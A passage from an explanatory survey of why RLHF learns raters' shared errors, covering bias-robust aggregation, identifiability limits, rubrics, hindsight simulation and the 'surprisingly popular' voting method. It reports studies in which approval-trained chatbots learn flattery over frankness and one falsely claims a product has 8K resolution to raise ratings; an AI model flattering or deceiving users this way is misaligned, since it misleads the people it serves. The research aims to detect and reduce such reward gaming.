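where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The reasoning behind the M term is fairly simple. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers, and in the researchers' model the learner has no reason to expect an answer outside that set to be better than average. At best, then, it finds the best of 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 log N) better than the average one.

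This function grows very slowly. When data are the limiting factor, doubling the improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also suggests that K should grow only as fast as log M, because training harder than the data support risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a reward model in place of people, this time one with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest model they trained, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

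In another version of the experiment, the researchers added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The best gold score still rose with the number of comparisons in much the same way, which is good evidence that more comparisons can overcome a great deal of random error. The experiment didn't include shared error, which would have meant reversing labels in a consistent direction, such as whenever the worse answer was longer. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

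### When most raters share the error

A system that keeps learning from ratings while it acts can get worse by becoming better at predicting approval. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) prove a version of this in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, where they measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

Consider a chatbot that must repeatedly choose between a frank reply worth 1.0 and a flattering one worth 0.6. Raters give them 0.7 and 0.8 on average. The proof, applied to this case, goes as follows:

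1. Measured by ratings, each frank reply loses 0.1 compared with a flattering one.
2. A good learning algorithm keeps its total loss in ratings over T rounds to at most the order of √(T ln T), which grows more slowly than T.
3. The number of frank replies can therefore grow no faster than that, so the chatbot gives the flattering reply in nearly every round.
4. Each flattering reply loses 0.4 of true reward. The true regret is therefore at least 0.4T, minus a term of order √(T ln T).

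The true regret grows in proportion to time, and the average loss per round approaches 0.4. A chatbot that ignored the ratings and chose at random would lose only 0.2 per round.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe this failure as a structural inevitability when bias is systematic. The proof also assumes that the bias is large enough to give the wrong action the highest score. If raters had given the frank reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.8, they would still have shared an error by understating the difference, but the chatbot would have learned to be frank.

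An obvious response is to give more weight to reliable raters. Dawid and Skene published a standard method for this in 1979, which estimates the correct answers and each rater's accuracy together. A common version starts from the majority's answers, scores each rater by how often they agree with those answers, gives the high scorers more weight, recalculates the answers and repeats until the results settle. It works well when a minority of raters are careless.

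Suppose ten people answer 100 questions. All ten answer 80 of them correctly. On each of the other 20, the same eight people give the same wrong answer and the other two give the correct one, so the first majority vote is wrong on those 20 questions. Measured against that vote, the eight score 100% for accuracy, and the two who were always right score 80%. Weighting the votes by these scores increases the method's confidence in the wrong answers.

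More ratings of the same sort would not correct this error. The votes on the 20 disputed questions are consistent with either the eight raters or the two being right. The method favours the majority because it assumes that most raters are usually right, and that assumption can't be tested using the votes.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in a simulation with ten raters and ten possible actions over 5,000 steps. It worked well when 20% of the raters shared a bias but failed at 60%. At 80%, its true regret grew linearly, as regret did when the learner averaged the ratings. They also tested a game in which a character crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Taking the median rating failed there too, because 80% of raters praised a worthless piece of candy, which made the median rating biased.

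The researchers' own method occasionally checks the ratings against a source outside the group of raters. In most of their settings, the learner obtains a trusted value for what just happened at a random tenth of steps, such as a penalty for stepping into the lava. It compares each person's rating with this value and multiplies that person's weight by e^(−η × discrepancy), where η sets how quickly the weight falls. Between checks, it learns from the weighted average of everyone's ratings.

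If the average discrepancy of biased raters is at least γ higher than that of truthful ones, each check multiplies the ratio of biased to truthful weight by at most e^(−ηγ). With eight biased raters, two truthful ones, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the biased group starts with four times the truthful group's weight. After ten checks, it has less than 3% of the truthful group's weight. In the simulations, the method recovered good behaviour even when 80% of raters were biased.

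The recovery works only if every truthful rater agrees with the checks better, on average, than every biased one, a condition Ghasemi and Crowley call informational dominance. This was easy to satisfy in the grid game because the raters who overpraised the candy also understated the danger of the lava, so a check on the lava exposed them. A rater biased only about candy would have passed that check. Human raters could easily be like this, since a person who always notices an arithmetic mistake may still enjoy flattery.

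The condition also requires some raters to be truthful. In the hundred-question example, every rater had the same 30% chance of being right on the hard questions, so there was no reliable minority to find. When Ghasemi and Crowley made all the raters biased, every method failed. They say that their learner then distrusted every rater and fell back on random behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with their published algorithm, which rescales the raters' weights to sum to 1 after every check, so at least one rater always has a positive weight.

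The checks were also quite powerful. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the settings list the true reward as the checking signal. The theorem about raters who adapt to avoid detection assumes the checks are correct on average, and a bias of up to twice the checks' typical error can still remain. The results show that a small amount of trustworthy information can make a large amount of biased feedback useful, but they don't show where that information would come from when nobody can verify the work.

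### Can the labels show that raters are wrong?

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, tries to quantify the limits of biased feedback. In its model, a fraction α of cases are hard, and two possible worlds differ only in which actions are best in those cases. In the "plus" world, raters favour the better action in a hard case with probability ½ + ε. In the "minus" world, the probability is ½ − ε, so they are wrong more often than right. On easy cases, the labels are coin flips. The learner must work out which world it is in.

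Gaikwad's main theorem states that after n comparisons, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε).

γ is the average loss from following the best policy for the wrong world, and κ measures how much a single hard comparison is supposed to reveal about which world is real. Gaikwad calls the theorem a finite-sample impossibility result, but the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. If 5% of cases are hard and ε = 0.1, then κ is about 0.081, and the minimum loss is about 0.17γ after 100 comparisons, 0.004γ after 1,000, and less than 10⁻¹⁸γ after 10,000. As stated, the theorem limits how quickly a learner can close the gap but doesn't show that the gap must remain.

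A lower bound that vanishes doesn't show that the true loss vanishes too. In the environment that Gaikwad specifies for simulations, the loss does not. There are two actions, a₀ and a₁, and in every hard case the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. Take a hard case where a₁ is better in the plus world, with ε = 0.1:

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | a₁ | a₀ |
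| Chance that a rater prefers the better action | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a rater prefers a₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the minus world, raters choose the better action, a₀, 40% of the time, so they choose a₁ 60% of the time. The learner sees which action a rater chose, and the chance of seeing a₁ is the same in both worlds: ½ + ε in general, ½ − ε in hard cases where a₀ is better in the plus world, and ½ in easy cases. Every sequence of labels, however long, is therefore equally likely in the two worlds.

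The theorem's mistake is to calculate κ as if the learner could see whether the rater chose the better action. That differs between the worlds, but to observe it the learner would have to know which action was better. For the labels the learner actually sees, κ is zero, so the bound stays at γ/4 for every n.

A direct argument gives a larger figure. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner must behave the same way in both. Whatever it does in a hard case is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its losses in the two worlds add up to γ. In at least one world it must therefore lose γ/2 or more, which is no better than guessing. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because even unlimited data cannot distinguish between the rival explanations.

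The same problem undermines Gaikwad's more hopeful second theorem, in which a learner can overcome the bias if an oracle flags hard cases. The learner would collect labels on the flagged cases and use a majority test to decide which world it was in. But on the hard cases in the table, raters would prefer a₁ 60% of the time in either world, so the learner still couldn't tell whether the raters were misleading it.

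Knowing the right answer in some of the hard cases would help. The learner could then count how often raters agreed with the known answers, as the majority test requires. With ε = 0.1, the inequality in Gaikwad's proof implies that 150 such cases would be enough to identify the world with at least 95% confidence. After that, the learner could use unlimited ordinary ratings, reversing them on hard cases if necessary. Ghasemi and Crowley's outside checks supply the same kind of information.

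The failure also depends on the ranking flipping completely. If a third action were worse than the other two in both worlds, raters comparing it with a₀ would prefer a₀ 60% of the time in the plus world and 40% of the time in the minus world. Because the right answer is already known, enough of these comparisons would reveal which world was real. This works only under the model's assumption that raters who misjudge a₀ and a₁ misjudge everything in hard cases. A real rater might recognise an obviously terrible answer every time and still consistently choose wrongly between two plausible ones.

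### When the raters make no mistakes

Even perfect raters may not provide enough information if developers ask them only which answer is better. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study an ideal case in which a developer can get unlimited comparisons that always correctly identify the more useful answer.

Their theory treats a language model as a collection of strategies learned before RLHF, such as answering directly or working through a problem cautiously. Further training changes which strategy the model uses for which question. Because there are far more possible questions than strategies, the model can't always tell which strategy suits a given question. It has to find strategies that do well across groups of questions it sees as alike.

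In the simplest case, the model can't tell three questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. Here is a version of the researchers' example with numbers filled in. The values show how useful each strategy's answer is, and strategy C has two possible sets of values:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
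| C, if it is nearly as good as the winner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| C, if it is nearly worthless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The rankings are the same for both versions of C. From best to worst, they are A, C, B on the first two questions and B, C, A on the third. But C is the best strategy overall in one version and the worst in the other, so someone who has only the rankings cannot tell which version is true, however many rankings there are.

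Zhao and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that standard RLHF behaves like a Borda count, a voting system that awards points by rank. First place earns two points, second earns one and last earns none, so A gets four points, C three and B two. RLHF would therefore choose A, even when C is much more useful.

Their main theorem extends this to every pretrained model in their framework and every method of learning from rankings. For each combination, there is some goal for which the best model the developer could have produced outperforms the trained model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real goals are of this kind. RLHF has clearly worked well for teaching models to follow instructions.

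Random error can help here. The standard Bradley-Terry model infers the sizes of differences from how often raters choose each answer, which would be impossible if raters were perfectly consistent. But developers would have to know how the frequencies relate to the sizes, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can count on knowing this in practice. They also prove that a different version of the model, in which the chance of winning is proportional to usefulness, can lead to poor results.

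The researchers think the problem may help explain why RLHF has improved reasoning less than training on problems with checkable answers has. Reasoning models often backtrack, or stop to reconsider a step. Most of the backtracking they examined in one such model, DeepSeek R1, served no purpose on the problem it was solving. But a model that can't tell in advance when it will make a mistake may do better overall if it double-checks often. Backtracking would then resemble strategy C, which often loses a single comparison to a more direct answer but gives the best results across many questions.

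To test whether ratings would discourage backtracking, Zhao and colleagues paired two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This is only indirect evidence about people, and the researchers did not train a model on these preferences. Still, it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, so ratings could discourage backtracking, a useful habit, even if no rater makes a mistake.

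This limit comes from the format of the feedback, which developers can change. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a few numerical scores to the rankings is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. In the example, a single accurate score for C on the first question would distinguish 0.9 from 0.1. But the scores have to reflect how useful the answers really are, and a rater who is fooled about which answer is better is likely to give misleading scores too.

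## Can better instructions or better raters remove it?

When raters share an error, collecting more ratings won't remove it, but a developer can try to prevent it by explaining the task better or hiring more skilled raters. Which of these works depends on why the raters make the error.

Take a long medical answer. A patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an AI whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The AI writes 900 warm, well-organised words, and in the seventh paragraph it says that ibuprofen is fine with food. In fact the combination can cause serious bleeding. A rater might still approve the answer, for several reasons:

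| Cause of the error | Why the rater approves | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood criterion | They think "helpful" means reassuring | Clearer instructions |
| Carelessness or fatigue | They skip the seventh paragraph | Better pay, more time, screening |
| Missing expertise | They don't know that the drugs interact | A doctor or pharmacist |
| Missing information | They can't see the earlier message that mentions warfarin | Showing more, or asking later |
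| A task nobody can judge | The AI has proposed a new treatment with unknown long-term effects | None of these |

These remedies aren't interchangeable. Paying a layperson more won't teach them pharmacology, and a pharmacist who thinks the task is to reward kindness will reward the kind answer. To find the cause, a developer can try the remedies one at a time on a sample of answers. The instructions were at fault if raters change their minds when they reread the criterion, whereas raters who do so only when told about the drug interaction lacked expertise.

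### Clearer instructions

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but agreement between the researchers and Scale was still low, partly because many pairs of outputs were similar, with no clearly right answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with the researchers on about 73% of comparisons and with one another on 72%. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about as often, although Ouyang and colleagues had chosen them with a screening test. Labellers who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time.

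Agreement is a poor measure of whether instructions have worked. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick it or both reject it, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% gives p ≈ 0.84. But the more popular answer may be the worse one, so the raters could be right either 84% or 16% of the time.

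A clear instruction can even lead raters to make the same mistake. If a developer told them to reward reassurance, they would probably agree more about the warfarin answer but rate it too highly. InstructGPT's habit of hedging may have had a similar cause, since its labellers were told to reward humility.

Raters can also understand the criterion but misjudge what the AI will learn from their choice. For example, one answer might tell a patient how to adjust their warfarin dose, while another tells them to ask a pharmacist. If the dosing advice happens to be correct, a rater might prefer it. But an AI that learns to give dosing advice may get the next patient's dose wrong, so the cautious answer could be the better one to reward.

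In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about an AI's abilities affect people's choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if a learner copied it imperfectly. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

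The analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only the choices they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group made safer choices than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the third group.

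The researchers also simulated a learner crossing a grid with cliffs. When the learner moved at random half the time, a simulated labeller who knew this produced a higher average return than one who assumed perfect control (−7.36 against −8.45). When it moved at random only a tenth of the time, the labeller who assumed perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47), so accurate beliefs don't always help. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an AI's known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour, though they note that some labellers may lack the technical knowledge to use this information.

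Developers can also change the rating scale. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale, to predict how a wider group would answer. A method that learned from past patterns of answers needed 54% fewer people than simple averaging to reach the same accuracy, but it had almost no advantage when the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no. A finer scale would help a developer learn from fewer ratings how much people like the warfarin answer, but not whether the drugs interact.

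### Pay, time and screening

Careful recruitment still leaves a lot of disagreement. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on previous work. Fifty people took a qualifying test that required them to judge at least nine out of ten easy comparisons correctly. The researchers chose 16 of them and paid them $16 an hour. Across 11 kinds of task, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%.

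No group had lower pay or looser screening, so we can't tell how much carelessness these measures prevented. Easy comparisons are a reasonable way to catch raters who aren't reading, but they don't test specialist knowledge. A careful layperson could pass them and still approve the warfarin answer.

Dropping the weakest raters may not help much either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, excluding workers with poorer agreement rates did not help, but taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Screening out inconsistent people, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, can change many verdicts without showing which are right.

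Tired raters may make random errors, such as skipping a paragraph, but those who work under the same conditions may also start to err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. Such a rater might approve the warfarin answer for its warmth. Comparing their ratings with their colleagues' would not expose the problem if the colleagues were under the same strain.

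Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so their average rating is about as precise as that of 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

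Their audit framework, published in September 2026, describes how to look for the effect. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material, but only the companies that hold the rating records could run it. Outsiders can study the finished models instead. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. It measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validation to practical suggestions.

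If distressed raters influenced a model, these features should be pronounced on the trauma and loneliness prompts and close to normal on the factual ones. Equal warmth on all prompts would suggest that training made the model friendlier in general. Even the predicted pattern could have other causes, such as a deliberate design choice, so showing that the raters caused it would require data about them or a controlled experiment. The audit is still a proposal. If the hypothesis is right, the remedy is better working conditions for raters, including psychological support and limits on exposure to distressing material.

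### Experts and the rubrics they write

A pharmacist would probably catch the error about ibuprofen. But experts can also share errors, as Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked art professionals and laypeople to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The professionals were better at telling expensive works from cheap ones, but both groups guessed too low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, while a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time.

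Prelec and colleagues explain that people who are unsure rely on the shared knowledge that expensive art is rare. This is sensible for each person, but a vote counts that knowledge once for every voter. A panel of doctors could make a similar mistake about a rare side effect, because each doctor knows it is rare.

Choosing the right experts also matters. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had students predict American football games. A majority vote of all the students was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 59% for a vote of those who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz. For US election races, choosing people by a test raised accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.6%. People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics did worse than the full group, at 77.3%.

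Experts are too scarce to read every answer an AI produces in training. They can instead write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should contain, and leave the checking to someone else or to a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight, and calculate

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

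Here is how a short rubric might work for the warfarin question, using their weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Long, warm answer | Short, blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain, friendly language | 0.3 | Yes | No |
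| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.90** |

A grader who knows nothing about warfarin can apply this rubric and prefer the safer answer. But if its writer had forgotten the first criterion, the warm answer would score 1.00 and the blunt one 0.84. With a rubric, the developer needs expertise once per question instead of once per answer, and any gap in the writer's knowledge affects the score of every answer to that question.

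Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics by training a small language model on medical questions, with another language model as the grader. They measured the results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians wrote the grading rubrics:

| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A simple 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| A 1–10 rating with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
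| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Some of the rise from 23.9% to 32.0% may come from the rubric writer's greater knowledge rather than from asking a clearer question, because Gunjal and colleagues generally used stronger models to write the rubrics than to grade with them. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which could favour models trained on rubrics. However, rubric training also helped on a multiple-choice science test, where the score was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than with simple ratings.

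Generic rubrics worked less well. Criteria such as "response contains correct information" apply to every question, but they leave the grader to work out what is correct. Rubrics can help even when there is an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes using them to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics that checking only the final answer would miss.

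### Asking again after the consequences

Sometimes the developer already has the information a rater needs. If the patient mentioned warfarin three messages ago, the developer can show the rater the whole conversation. Giving raters the information they need is harder when it doesn't exist yet, such as whether a patient who follows the advice will bleed.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a person who rates advice on the spot has to predict what will happen if someone follows it. The advice itself shapes that prediction, so an AI can earn a higher rating by making the person too optimistic. The researchers distinguish two ways to value an answer:

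- Foresight value is the average benefit over the outcomes that the person expects after reading it.
- Hindsight value is the average benefit over the outcomes that a separate model of the world predicts.

An answer can raise its foresight value by changing what the person believes, but if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, the answer can change its hindsight value only by changing what the person does.

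In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a chatbot gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and a language model simulates the result. The evaluator sees this result before choosing between two interactions. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. The researchers scored a customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

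A customer may need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the customer may expect a utility close to 1, but buying it gives them −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, they buy nothing and get 0. The lie therefore looks better than the truth before the purchase but worse afterwards. In an example from the study, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told this lie, while one trained with hindsight admitted that no option had 8K.

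In simulations, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while true utility fell. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained in the two ways, across ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
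| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so collecting more immediate ratings would have been a poor way to find the better one. The study is good evidence that asking people later can reveal a large error, but weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model supplied the training feedback and people only tested the results.

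The method also needs a simulator that predicts outcomes accurately. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator still gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, since the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. This is an advantage, but if the simulator wrongly treated warfarin and ibuprofen as compatible, it would show the patient recovering, and the evaluator would reward the dangerous answer. Training could then favour advice whose outcomes the simulator overestimates.

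Hindsight can be one-sided too. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information. Similarly, if an AI scares a patient away from a safe medicine, the patient may never learn that it was safe, so their later ratings won't correct the AI's excessive caution. The researchers also simulate an evaluator with full information, which would avoid this problem, but only where someone has that information. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

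### Asking raters what other raters will say

Suppose 40% of raters recognise that the warfarin answer is dangerous. The developer doesn't know which 40%, and a majority vote discards what they know. Weighting votes by confidence won't reliably help, because the people who are wrong may be just as confident. Prelec and colleagues give an example of two questions that drew the same votes and confidence levels but had different correct answers.

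In the "surprisingly popular" method, each person gives their own answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it is in the minority.

For example, suppose the ibuprofen advice is unsafe and raters judge whether it is safe. Because many people don't know about the interaction, 60% of the raters call it safe. If the advice were safe, 90% would call it safe. The raters know both percentages, start out thinking the advice is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and treat their own impressions as evidence.

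1. The 60% who say "safe" put the probability that it is safe at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. They predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say "safe".
2. The 40% who say "unsafe" put the probability that it is safe at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. They predict that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% will say "safe".
3. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%.
4. Only 60% actually say "safe", which is fewer than predicted. "Unsafe" gets 40% of the votes against a prediction of 26.8%, so the method correctly selects it.

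If the advice were safe, 90% would say so, which is more than the average prediction of 76.8%, so the method would select "safe". A majority vote selects "safe" in both cases.

The method works here because each rater's prediction is a mixture of 60% and 90% and must fall between them. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so the developer can compare it with the predictions to see which possibility is real, without having to know the two figures. Predictions can therefore sometimes settle a question that unlimited votes alone could not.

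Real people don't do these calculations, but their predictions tend to follow their own answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites evidence of this false consensus effect, in which people who give an answer expect it to be more common than those who answer differently do.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The questions included 80 images of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. The improvement was largest for US state capitals (48% fewer errors) and smaller for general knowledge (14% fewer). In the general knowledge study, people predicted a nearly even split on most questions, so their predictions gave the method little information.

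The method can do worse than majority voting when people know little about the subject. In Rutchick and colleagues' football study, it was right 51.4% of the time across all the students, compared with 53.9% for the majority. Among students who did well on the quiz, it did slightly better than the majority, at 60.2% against 59%. Among basketball fans and students predicting 465 games, it was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the majority.

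The method also fails if the votes don't depend on the truth. If 60% of raters would call the advice safe whether or not it was, and they knew this, they would correctly predict 60%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. If raters underestimate how persuasive the answer is, the method can make matters worse. For example, if they predict that 85% will say "safe" and 95% do, it will favor "safe" more strongly than the vote alone seems to justify.

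The surprisingly popular method may lose its advantage when language models do the rating. Ai, Pan and colleagues (*Beyond Majority Voting*, 2025) prove that in their setting a majority vote gives the correct answer at least as large an expected lead as the surprisingly popular method. They argue that language models share less of the systematic bias the method exploits in people. But they calculated the predicted votes from how the models' answers correlated across many questions, instead of asking the models to predict the votes on each one. Such averages can't capture the knowledge that a particular question fools most people, so the result is little evidence about how the method works when human raters predict the votes themselves.

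Raters might also manipulate the result by giving false predictions. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying them according to the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of votes to its predicted share. In the warfarin example, "unsafe" scores about +0.4 and "safe" about −0.2. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same rule to train a language model to be less sycophantic.

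### How much of the error belongs to the question?

What raters would say depends on how and when developers ask them, but the argument that raters define the specification gap assumes their answers are fixed. The shoppers who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5, then 2.65 once they knew whether their purchase met their needs. Dandekar and colleagues' participants judged the same kinds of driving differently after watching a one-off video. The raters who knew about warfarin already knew about it before anyone asked them to predict the vote.

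Some of the gap comes from how developers collect ratings, and they can remove that part without finding more capable raters. This is the best case for better instructions, defined broadly as everything a developer asks and shows raters. A developer who blames human judgement for an error before trying a better question may be giving up too early.

An instruction cannot give raters an ability they lack. "Approve only medically accurate answers" is clear, but a layperson can't follow it if they don't know that the drugs in an answer interact. They will probably judge by signs they can recognise, such as whether the answer sounds like something a doctor would write. The remedies that worked all used better questions to bring existing knowledge into the ratings. The shop had a table of product features, the rubric writers had medical knowledge or a reference answer, and some voters knew the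 state capitals.

An AI may propose a treatment whose long-term effects nobody knows. A doctor can check that the proposal doesn't contradict established medicine, but can't write a rubric that separates a good untested idea from a bad one. A simulator would have to guess the outcome, and the surprisingly popular method would have no informed minority to find. AI tools might extend what raters can judge. Without such tools, developers can ask raters to skip these answers, which keeps guesses out of the training data but leaves the AI with no human feedback on the tasks people find hardest to judge.

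## Can the raters' errors be modelled and corrected for?

If raters always give confident essays 10 points too many, a developer who knows this can subtract 10 points. But the size of the bias is hard to learn, because an average rating of 70 could come from an essay worth 70 and unbiased raters, or from an essay worth 60 and raters who add 10 points. A million more ratings would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

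Researchers have studied this problem for human behaviour in general. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's behaviour to look for the reward they were pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Fitting a reward model to people's comparisons is similar to IRL, because choosing an answer is a kind of behaviour.

### A complete record of behaviour

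Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, posed a simplified version of the task called the easy goal inference problem. It assumes a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The problem is to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The table would include the person's rating of every possible output, so it would contain everything a developer could learn by collecting more of their ratings. Even with this information, Christiano considered the problem wide open.

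Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this does not correct a rater's errors. For example, one rater approved the long, warm answer that wrongly told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was fine. A perfectly accurate model of this rater predicts the approval, and an AI that acts on the prediction gives the same bad advice. Christiano points out that predicting a person accurately only lets an AI imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

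The table would show that the rater changes their verdict after reading about the drug interaction and changes other verdicts after reading a misleading advertisement. A model can predict both changes perfectly without identifying which one corrects a mistake and which one introduces a mistake, so someone has to decide that.

Simple error models work well enough in narrow domains. For example, a system can treat a driver's small swerves as random noise around a sensible route. Christiano doubts that this will work for designing a city or running a company, where human decisions come from many interacting processes rather than a rational plan with noise added. Listing all the ways people fall short of their goals may be as hard as writing a complete model of their behaviour.

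### Several explanations for one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. The reward function gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner is the decision procedure, including all the person's biases, that turns those values into behaviour. An observer can see only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

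They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough.

Suppose a rater compares the warm, dangerous answer about ibuprofen with a blunt, correct one, and picks the warm one. Here are four pairs that fit the choice:

| Explanation | Reward for warm answer | Reward for blunt answer | Decision procedure |
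|---|---|---|---|
| Rational rater | 1 | 0 | Pick the answer with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational rater | −1 | 0 | Pick the answer with the lower reward |
| Indifferent rater | 0 | 0 | Pick the warmer answer, whatever the rewards |
| Uninformed rater | 0 | 1 | Pick the answer that seems better, without knowing that the drugs interact |

An AI that maximised the rational rater's reward would give the warm answer. One that maximised the anti-rational or uninformed rater's reward would give the blunt answer, and the indifferent rater's reward gives no reason to prefer either. More choices wouldn't rule out the rational, anti-rational or indifferent rater. However many choices the rater makes, an observer can explain them as rational by assigning a reward of 1 to everything the rater picked and 0 to everything they rejected, or as anti-rational by reversing the signs of those rewards. The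 observer can also explain them as indifferent by giving the rater a longer rule for choosing.

The same ambiguity exists in the Bradley-Terry model. Add a number k for how reliably the rater follows the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k × (r(A) − r(B))).

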